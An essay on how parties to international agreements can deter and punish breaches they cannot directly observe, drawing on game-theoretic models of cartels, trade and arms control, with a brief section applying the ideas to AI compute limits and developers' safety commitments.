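# Can parties to international agreements punish breaches they cannot observe?

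## Reciprocity and the problem of hidden breaches

Many international agreements govern what a state does at home. A government may promise not to make certain weapons in its laboratories, to cut emissions from its power stations, or to treat its prisoners decently. These are internal duties, meaning obligations about what a party does within its own territory or organisation, where the other parties cannot directly see it. A party bound by such a duty knows more about its own conduct than the parties relying on it do.

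Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing because states join them by choice and no third party can effectively hold them to the terms. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, similarly argued that whatever produces cooperation between sovereign governments must be compatible with each of them looking after itself. The mechanism usually proposed is reciprocity, in which each party complies on condition that the others do. Parties back it with retaliation, a cost that one party imposes on another in response to a believed breach, by suspending its own compliance or by other means.

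A party can punish a hidden breach of an internal duty only by responding to a signal, meaning anything observable whose probability changes when a party breaches. Signals might include unexplained electricity use or a defector's story. If cheating makes the signal more likely, it also makes punishment more likely, which may be enough to deter it. Verification, the agreed procedures by which parties check one another's compliance, can make signals more informative, though it rarely reveals the breach itself. It is much less clear how much this deters cheating and how often it punishes innocent parties.

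### How reciprocity deters a visible breach

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed to limit some weapon. If both comply, each gets 3 points a year. If both breach, each gets 1. If only one breaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, a state scores higher by breaching whatever the other does (5 against 3 if the other complies, 1 against 0 if it breaches), so both breach, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

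Compliance can pay when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which two powers can leave alone because each expects the other to retaliate against an attack in kind. Such a threat works only if both sides care enough about later years. The weight that a state gives next year's points relative to this year's is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If each side complies until the other breaches and never again after that, complying for good is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaching is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is therefore at least as good as breaching whenever δ is at least one half.

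More generally, let T be the payoff from breaching alone, R the payoff when both comply, and P the payoff when both breach. The threat deters if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Permanent punishment is the extreme case. With the numbers above, a single year of punishment can never deter a breach, because a loss of 2 points next year counts for less than a gain of 2 points now. Two years are enough if δ is above roughly 0.62.

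Patience can also make agreement harder to reach. States must first bargain over which agreement to enforce, and Fearon shows that the more they care about the future, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Barrett thinks regional problems are easier to solve than global ones, partly because fewer countries are involved and partly because neighbours deal with each other more often. But the calculation also assumes that each side learns at the end of every year what the other side did.

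### Four ways a breach can be unobservable

Calling a breach "unobservable" can mean four rather different things, and they leave different amounts of room for retaliation.

Some breaches leave no trace, so the other parties can only punish at random or not at all, and neither gives the violator a reason to stop. American tests of space-based missile defences in the 1980s came close to this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited testing "components" of such a system, at least on its traditional reading. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) describes how a special legal unit in the US Defense Department approved each test, usually because of power limits or design features that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily observe. The unit's rules were secret. Chayes and Chayes believe that it applied them conscientiously, but doubt that Washington would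 have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A Soviet analyst might have seen the same test whether or not the limits were real.

Other breaches make certain observable outcomes more likely. If one country's fleet takes more than its quota from a shared fishery, next year's catch will probably be poor, but a bad spawning season could have the same effect. The other parties can respond to a poor catch with punishment, but they will sometimes punish a party that did nothing wrong.

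A third possibility is that the evidence arrives late. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that one state may not feel the effects of another's breach for some time. The example above shows roughly how much delay matters. If the violator gains its 5 points for k years before anybody responds, deterrence requires δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is again one half. A state with δ = 0.95 would still be deterred by certain, permanent punishment 13 years after its first breach. Patient states can therefore be deterred despite long delays, if the gains from cheating come in steadily and the punishment still hurts when it comes. A secret weapons programme may meet neither condition, since retaliation may be pointless or too dangerous once the weapon exists. Carter administration officials had this problem in mind when they interpreted the "adequate verification" that Congress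 required of arms control agreements as detecting significant evasions in time to respond effectively, which is a much weaker demand than detecting every breach.

Finally, one party may know about a breach but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Dai gives an example from research on medieval trade, in which a merchant knew when his partner had cheated him but an outsider could not readily tell. A state that learns of a breach from a spy is in a similar position. It can suspend its own compliance, but it will struggle to persuade others to do the same, especially if showing them the evidence would expose the spy.

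The same breach can pass through several of these stages, for instance from a statistical oddity to private knowledge to public scandal.

### When suspending compliance costs the violator nothing

Internal duties raise a second difficulty, which would remain even if every breach were visible. *Reciprocity in International Relations* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes reciprocity as commonly responding in kind. For some duties, such a response is useless. A government that mistreats its own citizens loses nothing if another government starts mistreating its own citizens too.

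In the inequality above, T − P is the value of the partner's compliance to a party that is itself breaching. In an arms race it is large, because a cheat does much better against a rival that stays disarmed than against one that has rearmed. In the human rights case it is about zero, so the threat fails however patient the parties are. Pollution falls between the two. A state that secretly pollutes suffers when others resume polluting, but so does every state that complied. Mitchell, a political scientist who studied the regulation of oil pollution at sea, thought retaliatory non-compliance unlikely, partly because it cannot be aimed at the violator alone.

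Dai argues that states' interest in monitoring depends on whether they care about the victims of a breach. Trade breaches harm foreign exporters, whose governments file complaints for them. Human rights breaches usually harm the violating state's own people, and most of the treaty bodies rarely do more than collect reports that governments write about themselves.

Retaliation can take other forms. Keohane distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which a broader sense of obligation keeps parties behaving well. Specific reciprocity gives a party little leverage over another's internal duty, so it has to look for something else the violator wants. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argue that the success of reciprocity depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions within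 which states negotiate.

Oil tankers are a good example of what linkage can do. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that ships would no longer mix ballast water with oil residue. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The new rules made breaches visible and penalties expensive at once, so we cannot tell from this case how much either change would have achieved alone.

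### Does punishment matter much anyway?

All of this assumes that states breach agreements because they gain from it, and that fear of punishment stops them. Chayes and Chayes doubt both. They assume that states generally tend to comply. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules by default because constant recalculation takes too much effort, and states feel some obligation to keep their word. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or the required changes take time. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

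Some of their evidence shows how an observer who expects cheating might mistake missing reports for a sign of concealment. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report annual consumption. Most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they largely lacked the technical means to collect the data.

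Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good compliance record may only mean that states avoid promises they would be tempted to break. They give the example of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces, and states choose their treaties in much the same way.

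In their account, treaties vary in depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would have done without them. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and use a discount factor of 0.95 (the δ above). A punishment of only two periods is enough to sustain an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to lengthen. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These results assume that all breaches are observed. If some cheating went unnoticed, the same punishment would support only a shallower treaty.

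The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is suggestive but not decisive. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons mostly froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers. World trade rules grew deeper as their enforcement grew stronger. Governments authorised retaliation only once under the old trade agreement, whereas its successor of the 1990s made authorisation nearly automatic. The agreements that cut missiles and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War count against the thesis, because they were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is a fair reply, but it makes their thesis hard to refute.

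The two papers differ more on theory than on cases. Chayes and Chayes discuss a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the country's periphery. The United States kept the treaty in force and argued for years until Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. This looks like patient management, but Washington also imposed a penalty for the breach by tying progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, even if nobody called it retaliation. Some observers thought the Soviets had tested the limits earlier with radars up to 400 kilometres inside the border, and that American silence encouraged them to go further.

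For hidden breaches, I would put less weight on the good compliance record than either side does, because the record cannot include breaches that nobody found.

Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that no one can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They base their claim that states seldom deliberately flout treaties on "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs", but someone with only that familiarity would miss a well-concealed violation. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious arms agreement of the 1920s. So where a treaty requires a state to change its conduct substantially within its own borders, and the state would gain by cheating, the case that some punishment is needed looks strong. Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about how to interpret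 an apparent breach once it is detected, since ambiguity and incapacity can cause one as easily as bad faith.

### Two cases from AI

States might one day agree to limit the computing power used to train AI models. Training takes place inside data centres, and from outside a forbidden run can look much like a permitted one. States could look for violations through compute accounting, which means checking that declared, permitted activities explain all large-scale use of AI chips. A gap in the accounts would be only statistical evidence, and the state that found it would have to decide whether the cause was a secret project or bad bookkeeping. Suspending the agreement would at least hurt a violator that hoped to get ahead, because it would lose much of its advantage once its rival stopped complying too.

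AI developers also make safety commitments, public promises about how they test, secure or restrain their models. Outsiders mostly see what a company publishes about its tests, not the tests themselves. If one developer quietly skips a test and a competitor responds by skipping its own, the first developer may lose very little, so retaliation would probably deter breaches only if it came from customers, governments or others with something to withhold.

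---

The paragraph beginning "For hidden breaches in particular" mistakenly opens in the first person. Its first sentence should read "A good compliance record is weak evidence about hidden breaches, because it leaves out breaches that nobody found."

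## Theory: when an imperfect signal is enough to deter

Much of the theory of punishing on unreliable evidence comes from the study of cartels. The firms in a cartel agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each would earn more by secretly selling more than its share, and no court will enforce the agreement, so a cartel has much the same problem as a treaty about internal duties. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could survive if no firm could see what the others produced.

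### Price wars without cheating

The firms in their model see only the market price. It falls if one of them overproduces, but also when demand is weak, and they cannot observe demand directly. They therefore agree on a trigger price, and each firm keeps to its share as long as the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then go back to limiting output. Any rule under which parties comply until a stated signal appears and then punish for a stated time is a trigger strategy.

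A firm considering overproducing has to weigh a gain now against a higher risk of a price war. If the firms choose the trigger price and the length of the war well, overproducing is unprofitable and no firm does it. Weak demand will still sometimes set off a price war. The firms fight it even though they all know that demand was to blame, since each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat.

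Green and Porter explain that the firms know they would all start overproducing if they ignored low prices, because overproducing would then carry no risk. A single firm also can't do better by holding back output while the rest compete. No firm would therefore skip the price war alone, but the firms could still agree to skip it together, which would suit all of them after a false alarm. Governments in regular contact could easily do the same, and if every party expects that, the threat no longer deters breaches.

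In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling low enough to set off a ten-week price war, even when everybody complies. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. Porter had estimated similar figures for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this theory, a cartel may need price wars to survive, whereas the traditional view took them as a sign that it was collapsing. The railway figures fit the theory, but they don't rule out cheating by the railways.

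How well states can observe breaches affects what a treaty's record of sanctions shows. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the view, shared by Chayes and Chayes, that states rarely use sanctions because few violations are deliberate. But if states can see every breach, a threat that works never has to be carried out, so a lack of sanctions could also mean that threats are deterring breaches. If the signal is unreliable, even a threat that works should sometimes lead to punishment when no one has cheated. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, a treaty has about a one in five chance of going thirty years without one. A long record with no punishment would then suggest that the signal is unusually accurate or that the parties ignore it.

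### The condition for a treaty

The same reasoning gives a condition for treaties. Suppose that each party receives 1 per period from compliance, and that a party that secretly breaches receives an extra g that period. After each period, an alarm sounds with probability p if everyone complied (the false alarm rate) and q if one party breached (the detection rate). When it sounds, all parties suspend compliance for T periods, receive 0 in each, and then resume. Each party gives the next period a weight of d relative to the present one (the δ above).

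Let V be the value of the treaty to a party when everyone complies. It consists of 1 now, plus the discounted value of either carrying on or starting again after a suspension:

V = 1 + d[(1 − p)V + p·dᵀ·V]

Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (1 − d(1 − p) − p·dᵀ⁺¹).

A party that breaches once gains g and raises the probability of an alarm from p to q. An alarm costs it (1 − dᵀ)V, the difference between continuing now and continuing T periods later. So compliance holds if

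g ≤ d(q − p)(1 − dᵀ)V.

To show that a party would not gain from breaching repeatedly, it is enough to show that it would not gain from breaching once, because the party faces the same choice each time.

In one example, the temptation is g = 0.5, with d = 0.9, p = 0.05 and q = 0.35. The signal is fairly poor, since it misses about two breaches in three.

| Length of punishment | Largest gain it deters | Value of the treaty (V) |
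|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.26 | 9.6 |
| 2 periods | 0.47 | 9.2 |
| 3 periods | 0.65 | 8.9 |
| 10 periods | 1.36 | 7.7 |
| Permanent | 1.86 | 6.9 |

Punishment must last at least three periods to deter a breach, though two periods are almost enough. With three, the treaty is worth 8.9 to each party, compared with 10 if they could observe each other perfectly. Cooperation lasts 20 periods on average before a false alarm ends it, so the parties spend about 13 percent of their time punishing each other for breaches that never happened.

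Downs and colleagues point out that a violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, and that this gain may be more or less than the harm the breach did. An unreliable signal raises the required loss. In this example, the violator must lose at least g/(d(q − p)), or 1.85, from the suspension, which is nearly four times the gain from cheating.

With the same numbers but a worse signal, even permanent punishment fails to deter a breach if q is below about 0.13. If q equals p, the right-hand side of the condition is zero because a breach has no effect on the chance of punishment. The threat of punishment then gives the parties no reason to comply.

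### Why longer punishment cannot replace a better signal

The cost of false alarms depends on how much more likely an alarm is when somebody breaches. Call this ratio L, so that L = q/p. If the parties make the punishment just severe enough to deter, the treaty is worth, on average per period,

1 − g/(L − 1).

In the example L is 7, which gives about 0.92. The formula no longer includes the weight d. A smaller increase in risk is enough to deter more patient parties, but they lose just as much to false alarms. If L is no more than 1 + g, losses from false alarms cancel the entire benefit of the treaty. With a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a temptation of 0.5, a detection rate below 0.075 therefore cannot support this kind of treaty, however patient the parties are.

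Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) found such a loss in a partnership. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, give a numerical example. Two partners each choose to work or shirk, and see only whether their joint project succeeds. It succeeds with probability 5/6 if both work, 1/2 if one shirks and 1/6 if both do. Each partner earns 1 if both work, while a lone shirker earns 2. Working together would give them a combined payoff of 2, but no equilibrium gives them more than 1, however patient they are. The formula gives the same result, because failure is three times as likely when one partner shirks (1/2 against 1/6) and the temptation is 1, so each partner keeps only half of what they would earn if both worked.

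Parties could punish doubtful alarms lightly, or ignore them and punish the clearest ones hard. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) studied this choice for cartels in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*. Pearce later explained that punishing a wider range of signals less severely wastes more, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad (passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010). After each period of the best arrangement, the firms should therefore either restart it or begin the worst arrangement available.

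Suppose the parties in the worked example adopt a stricter definition of an alarm, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01 and the detection rate to 0.12. They now need eight periods of punishment instead of three, but the treaty is worth 9.5 instead of 8.9 because they rarely have to punish. The definition becomes too strict if it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.001 and the detection rate to 0.03. An alarm is then thirty times as likely after a breach, but even permanent punishment fails to deter because a breach so rarely triggers an alarm. Cooperation also resumes on schedule in the model, which may be optimistic after eight years of open rearmament. This is a reason to prefer shorter suspensions than the calculated ones.

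Forgiving alarms also weakens deterrence, because true alarms, like false ones, can usually be explained innocently. If the parties ignore half of all alarms at random, p falls to 0.025 and q to 0.175, and the largest gain that three periods of punishment can deter drops from 0.65 to 0.34. They would need five periods to restore deterrence. If they forgive every alarm that might be innocent, the threat of punishment disappears.

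An inquiry is much more useful if its results differ between compliance and cheating. Suppose it clears four out of five alarms when everyone has complied, but only one in five when somebody has cheated. Three periods of punishment are still enough to deter cheating, and V rises to about 9.8. So the parties can forgive some alarms and still deter cheating if the evidence that leads them to forgive is less likely after a breach.

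The parties can also reduce the temptation. In the example, cutting g from 0.5 to 0.45 makes two periods of punishment enough. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. Harstad and co-authors find something similar in a model of climate agreements. Countries invest heavily in green technology in advance, so they have less to gain from polluting later, and the necessary punishment is shorter and less likely to be triggered. In the model, small countries and those that benefit little from cooperation especially need to invest this way.

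All this concerns simple trigger strategies, and a cleverer scheme might do better. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, a lecture at MIT, presents a limit that applies to every equilibrium of every repeated game:

gain from breaching ≤ √[ d/(1 − d) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

Detectability measures how far a breach shifts the probabilities of the possible signals. If the only possible signals are an alarm and no alarm, it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which is about 1.9 in the worked example and zero if q equals p. The variance measures how much payoffs differ between good and bad times while the agreement operates as intended. Since the three terms multiply, very patient parties can deter breaches with a weak signal, but patience does not help if a breach leaves the signal probabilities unchanged. Unless the signal is extremely informative, payoffs have to vary, so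 parties who have done nothing wrong must go through bad times.

### A proposal to punish a trade deficit

In the late 1980s the United States Congress considered, but did not enact, a trigger strategy of this kind. The Gephardt amendment, named after Congressman Richard Gephardt, would have raised tariffs on Japanese goods if the American trade deficit with Japan passed a set level. Japan's official tariffs were fairly low, but the amendment's supporters believed hidden Japanese barriers were causing the deficit. Opponents said American industries simply could not compete.

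In *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information*, Riezman (1990) uses the proposed amendment to show how Green and Porter's model applies to trade. A government that has promised low tariffs can protect its industries in other ways. In simple models, a 10 percent tariff has the same effect as a 10 percent consumption tax combined with a 10 percent production subsidy, both of which look like domestic policy. Foreigners may therefore be unable to tell how protected a market is. Riezman describes the amendment as a threat that would discourage hidden protection to the extent that it affects the deficit.

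That qualification matters because a trade deficit also depends on exchange rates and on how much each country saves. Suppose, for illustration, that the deficit would pass the line 50 percent of the time if Japan's market were open and 60 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio L would be only 1.2. With a temptation of 0.5, L has to exceed 1.5, so no length of punishment would deter breaches in the model above. The supporters could have been right about hidden barriers and still have chosen a signal too weak to deter those barriers.

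Cheating must also move the signal in a direction that makes punishment more likely. In Riezman's model, two countries can keep tariffs low by agreeing to raise them for a time whenever imports fall too far, because hidden protection by either country reduces trade, given certain assumptions about demand. The agreement fails if they instead raise tariffs after any large movement in the terms of trade, meaning the price of one country's exports relative to the other's. Each country's hidden tariff moves that price in its own favour, so the two countries' tariffs push it in opposite directions, and cheating lowers the risk of punishment for one of the countries. Riezman suggests punishing each country only when the price moves in the direction that its own cheating would push it.

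The Gephardt amendment would have tied retaliation against Japan to the bilateral trade deficit, which hidden Japanese barriers would at least tend to increase. The deficit could not also have been used to police American promises, because hidden American barriers would tend to reduce it.

Congress did pass a different provision, Super 301. It directed the US Trade Representative to identify the countries and practices that most hindered American exports, with retaliation to follow if negotiations failed to remove those practices. This placed an investigation between the signal and the punishment. Whether this helped would depend on how well American officials could tell hidden protection from ordinary domestic policy, and the governments they accused might dispute their findings.

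### When the alarm does not name the culprit

Cartel members in the Green and Porter model cannot tell from the price who overproduced, so they punish everyone. A treaty with many members may face the same problem, for example if the only sign of cheating is the total amount of a pollutant in the air.

Collective punishment deters less effectively as membership grows. Suppose ten states each have an alarm like the one above, with a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.35, and all of them suspend the treaty when any alarm sounds. The chance that at least one alarm sounds in a given period is 40 percent if everyone complies and 59 percent if one state cheats. The ratio of the second chance to the first is now slightly below 1.5, so with a temptation of 0.5, no length of suspension would deter cheating. This happens because the parties ignore which alarm sounded, even though each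 alarm is as accurate as before.

When alarms point to particular states, the parties can punish those states alone. They can also make a suspected violator pay the others instead of suspending the treaty. Suspension destroys value for everyone, whereas a payment moves value from one party to another. A false alarm still hurts the state that pays, but the group as a whole loses much less.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed more generally that sufficiently patient parties can get close to the full benefits of cooperation if the signals let them distinguish statistically between breaches by different members. Wolitzky notes that the theorem allows the signals to be weak. The partnership above does not meet this condition because shirking by either partner affects the project in the same way. If one partner's shirking mostly led to poor quality and the other's to late delivery, the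 partners could infer from the kind of failure who had probably shirked. Ben-Porath and Kahneman report a similar pair of conditions, from Kandori and Matsushima, for parties that hold separate pieces of evidence and can announce what they know.

Some groups can sustain cooperation without identifying who cheated. In one model that Wolitzky describes, members of a population meet in random pairs and never learn whom they are dealing with. Each cooperates until somebody cheats it, and from then on cheats everyone it meets. Cheating therefore spreads from a single breach through the whole population and eventually harms the original violator, which deters patient members from cheating first. For a given level of patience, the threat fails to deter in a large enough population because the harm takes too long to reach the violator. The threat may also lack credibility, since a patient member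 who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread. Enforcing a treaty this way would be dangerous because a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

### Breaches that nobody intended

The false alarms discussed so far come from inaccurate signals. A government can also breach an agreement unintentionally, perhaps because it cannot control a local factory or lacks trained inspectors. Accurate signals of such breaches raise the alarm rate among parties that are trying to comply.

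Suppose a party that is trying to comply still breaches by accident in one period out of ten, and that an accidental breach is as detectable as a deliberate one. The alarm rate for such parties rises from 0.05 to 0.08. Three periods of punishment still deter deliberate cheating, but V falls from 8.9 to 8.4. If accidental breaches occur in one period out of five, the alarm rate is 0.11, deterrence requires four periods of punishment, and V falls to about 7.5.

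Both sides suffer when they suspend cooperation after an accident, so both gain if the weaker party becomes more capable. A rich state that pays a poor one to carry out a policy therefore has a reason to fund training and equipment too. If the rich state can instead demand compensation for each apparent failure, accidents do it little harm, and it has much less reason to prevent them unless cooperation would otherwise be impossible. So mutual suspension may encourage more help than compensation does, even though it looks wasteful because it also hurts the victim.

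Governments may also breach deliberately under pressures they could not foresee when they signed. Downs and Rocke argued in 1995 that trade agreements should tolerate some violations because a government cannot know in advance when a domestic industry will demand protection. Severe punishment might keep it from signing at all. Rosendorff and Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, similarly treat escape clauses as a rational response to uncertainty. World trade rules include one that lets a country suspend its obligations when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry.

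An escape clause can also make hidden breaches easier to deter. If governments in difficulty can say so openly and accept a penalty, they will account for fewer of the remaining suspected breaches. The penalty has to be high enough to keep governments from invoking the clause for convenience, but low enough that they prefer it to hiding a breach.

Schwartz and Sykes argue in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* that governments set up formal sanctions to reduce the penalty for violations, which had previously depended on unilateral retaliation and loss of reputation. This conflicts with Downs and colleagues' reading of the 1990s trade reforms as stronger enforcement. The two accounts are partly compatible, because retaliation can become more certain and less severe at the same time, and deterrence depends on both certainty and severity. But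 they disagree about whether the old penalties were too weak or too strong, and the condition above cannot settle that without an estimate of how much governments stood to gain from cheating.

### Late alarms and decisive breaches

Punishment deters less when evidence of a single breach arrives late. With d at 0.9, each extra period of delay reduces the gain that punishment can deter by roughly a tenth. Three periods of punishment could deter a gain of 0.65 if the evidence arrived at once, but only about 0.48 if it arrived three periods late, so they would no longer deter a breach that gains 0.5. The parties could make up for the delay with a longer suspension.

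Waiting to punish can help if evidence accumulates. Suppose the parties wait until the end of ten periods, then punish only if there have been three or more alarms. A party that complies throughout has about a 1 percent chance of reaching three, and a party that cheats in every period has a 74 percent chance. This works well against steady cheating but does little about a single breach, which raises the probability of punishment only from about 1 percent to 3 percent. Wolitzky explains that this problem limits all such review strategies, because the longer the review, the less likely it is that any one breach decides the outcome.

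Checking more often doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Monthly reviews allow a faster response than annual ones, but each contains less information, so the parties may just get more chances to misread the evidence.

A longer suspension does not deter a violator that will soon be beyond punishment, as a state that has finished a secret weapon might be. In that case, the number of periods the state needs to finish the weapon matters more than its patience.

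Suppose that a state's secret project takes k periods and that each period brings an alarm with probability 0.35. An alarm before the project is complete stops it and leads to permanent punishment. The state earns its usual 1 a period while the project runs, and if it finishes without an alarm it receives a prize worth W in total. As before, d is 0.9 and the false alarm rate is 0.05. If the project takes one period, the threat of punishment deters only if W is below about 10, roughly the value of a lifetime of perfectly observed compliance. This limit rises to about 25 for a three-period project and about 68 for a five-period one, because the state must avoid an alarm in every period. Raising the detection rate from 0.35 to 0.6 would increase the limit for a one-period project only from 10 to 16, so slowing the project to three periods would raise the limit more than this large improvement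 in detection.

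## Theory: private evidence, outside judges and inspection

The calculations so far assume that every party sees the same alarm. But a government's evidence is often a private signal, which the other parties can neither see nor check. If the government then suspends its own compliance, the accused party cannot tell whether the government is punishing a suspected breach or using the accusation as an excuse to commit one.

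The accuser also has reasons to be dishonest. It may invent evidence of a breach when it wants a break from the agreement, or say nothing about real evidence because punishing the breach would hurt it too much. Neither problem arises in Green and Porter's cartel model, where every firm sees the same price.

### Announcing a punishment with a tariff

In *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Park (2009) works out how well two countries can enforce a trade agreement using only private evidence. Each can protect its industries openly with a tariff or, as in Riezman's model, secretly. Each sees its own gains from trade and some of the random shocks that affected them. Low gains suggest that the other country is cheating but do not prove it, and neither country can work out what the other has seen.

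The countries follow what Park calls private trigger strategies. A country imposes no open tariff until its private evidence of a breach crosses a set threshold. It then openly imposes the tariff that would suit it best if it ignored the future. Both countries can see this tariff, so both know that a punishment has begun. They keep their tariffs high for an agreed time and then return to the agreement. The accused country still cannot check whether its accuser had any evidence, so the rules have to remove the incentive to lie.

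Whether a country follows its private evidence of a breach depends on the length of the tariff war. The country that starts the war gains at first, because the other has not yet raised its own tariff, and loses afterwards. If the war is too short, a country will start one even without evidence, and if it is too long, no country will start one even with real evidence. A country is willing to follow its evidence only if the gain and the loss are equal, so the countries cannot freely choose how long to punish.

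Suppose each party gets 1 per period if both comply and 0 if neither does. If only one complies, it gets −0.5 and the other gets 1.5. As before, d is 0.9, the false alarm rate is 0.05 and the detection rate is 0.35. A party that openly suspends compliance gains 0.5 in that period. A second period, with both sides suspending, would cost it about 0.8, so it would never punish if the second period were certain. The parties can make the expected cost equal the gain by drawing lots, so that the second period follows about 62 percent of the time. If both suspend at once, the expected cost of what follows has to be twice as large as when only one does. Otherwise a party could gain by cheating and then openly suspending compliance.

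Under these rules, a single breach leaves a party slightly worse off, since it gains 0.50 and loses about 0.51 in expected punishment. But a party that breaches in every period until it is punished can expect a total of 9.3 points, while one that always complies can expect 9.0. Repeated cheating is worthwhile because a party that cheated last period does not know whether the other side noticed. If it did, punishment is coming anyway, and cheating again adds little to the risk. When alarms were public, rules that deterred a single breach also deterred repeated breaches. Here the detection rate would have to rise to about 0.45 to deter both.

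Countries in Park's model choose how much to cheat, not just whether to cheat, and the same problem could lead them to add a little more hidden protection each year. Park shows that the strategies can work if each further increase in hidden protection raises the chance of an alarm by more than the last. In Park's numerical examples, doubling the hidden protection quadruples the amount it adds to that chance. This condition seems plausible for trade, where ordinary fluctuations may hide a small subsidy but will not hide a large one. It is less plausible for a secret laboratory, which may be hardest to hide during construction and easy to expand afterwards.

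Even when the strategies work, the countries do best by leaving some hidden protection in place. Very small barriers do almost no economic harm and barely affect the signal. To eliminate them, the countries would have to act on weaker evidence and fight more tariff wars. Park sees similar restraint in how the United States protects its patents and copyrights abroad. The US Trade Representative threatens sanctions mainly against countries with the most harmful practices and places others on a watch list.

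Private trigger strategies can also fail completely. If the accused country can raise its own tariff immediately, the accuser gains nothing by acting first, so it has no reason to start a costly tariff war. Fast retaliation, which usually helps deter visible breaches, can therefore discourage countries from reporting hidden ones. A country too small to affect world prices also has no reason to start a tariff war, because it gains nothing from a tariff.

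### Why not just share the evidence?

The parties could announce what they have seen and base punishment on the announcements. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) and *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) showed that this can restore cooperation. A party can make a false announcement as easily as a true one, so it needs a reason to be honest. In these models, a party's report affects what happens to others but not its own future payoff, so the party gains nothing by lying. With three states, for example, one could report on another, and any fine could go to the third.

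Park gives two reasons to doubt that this would work between states. Governments are reluctant to accuse another government of a breach that did not hurt them, since the accusation may damage relations. They also rarely pay each other compensation for violating trade agreements. If they punish breaches with tariffs instead, the accuser's report affects its own payoff, so it again has an incentive to lie.

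*On the Role of Retaliation in Trade Agreements* (Martin and Vergote, 2008) models governments that privately know how much domestic pressure they face to protect an industry, and that have an incentive to exaggerate it. They could stay honest without retaliation if they could compensate each other with money. But when import tariffs are their only instrument, very patient governments need some retaliation to maximise their joint welfare.

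### A judge with no better evidence

An outside judge can help even if it knows no more than the parties. Park compares private trigger strategies with a system in which the World Trade Organization (WTO) decides when each country may punish. In the model, the WTO sees the evidence each country holds but does not combine it to reach a better verdict. But it has nothing to gain from a tariff war, so the countries no longer have to choose a punishment that keeps the accuser honest.

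In the numerical example above, the accused party loses 2 points when there is an alarm, while the accuser breaks even. Suppose a judge lets the accuser alone suspend compliance for one period. The accused then loses 1.5 points and the accuser gains 0.5, so their combined loss is 1 point instead of 2. The parties could not use this punishment without a judge, because each would claim to have seen an alarm in every period. This punishment also deters less, so the parties have to compensate by acting on weaker evidence.

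Park finds that this brief, one-sided punishment is best when a country that keeps to the agreement rarely sets off a false alarm. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is best whenever the chance of a false alarm is below 25 percent per period. Raising the discount factor to 0.9 in Park's formula lowers this limit to 13 percent. If the chance is above a threshold that lies between one third and one half, the best available punishment is a permanent tariff war.

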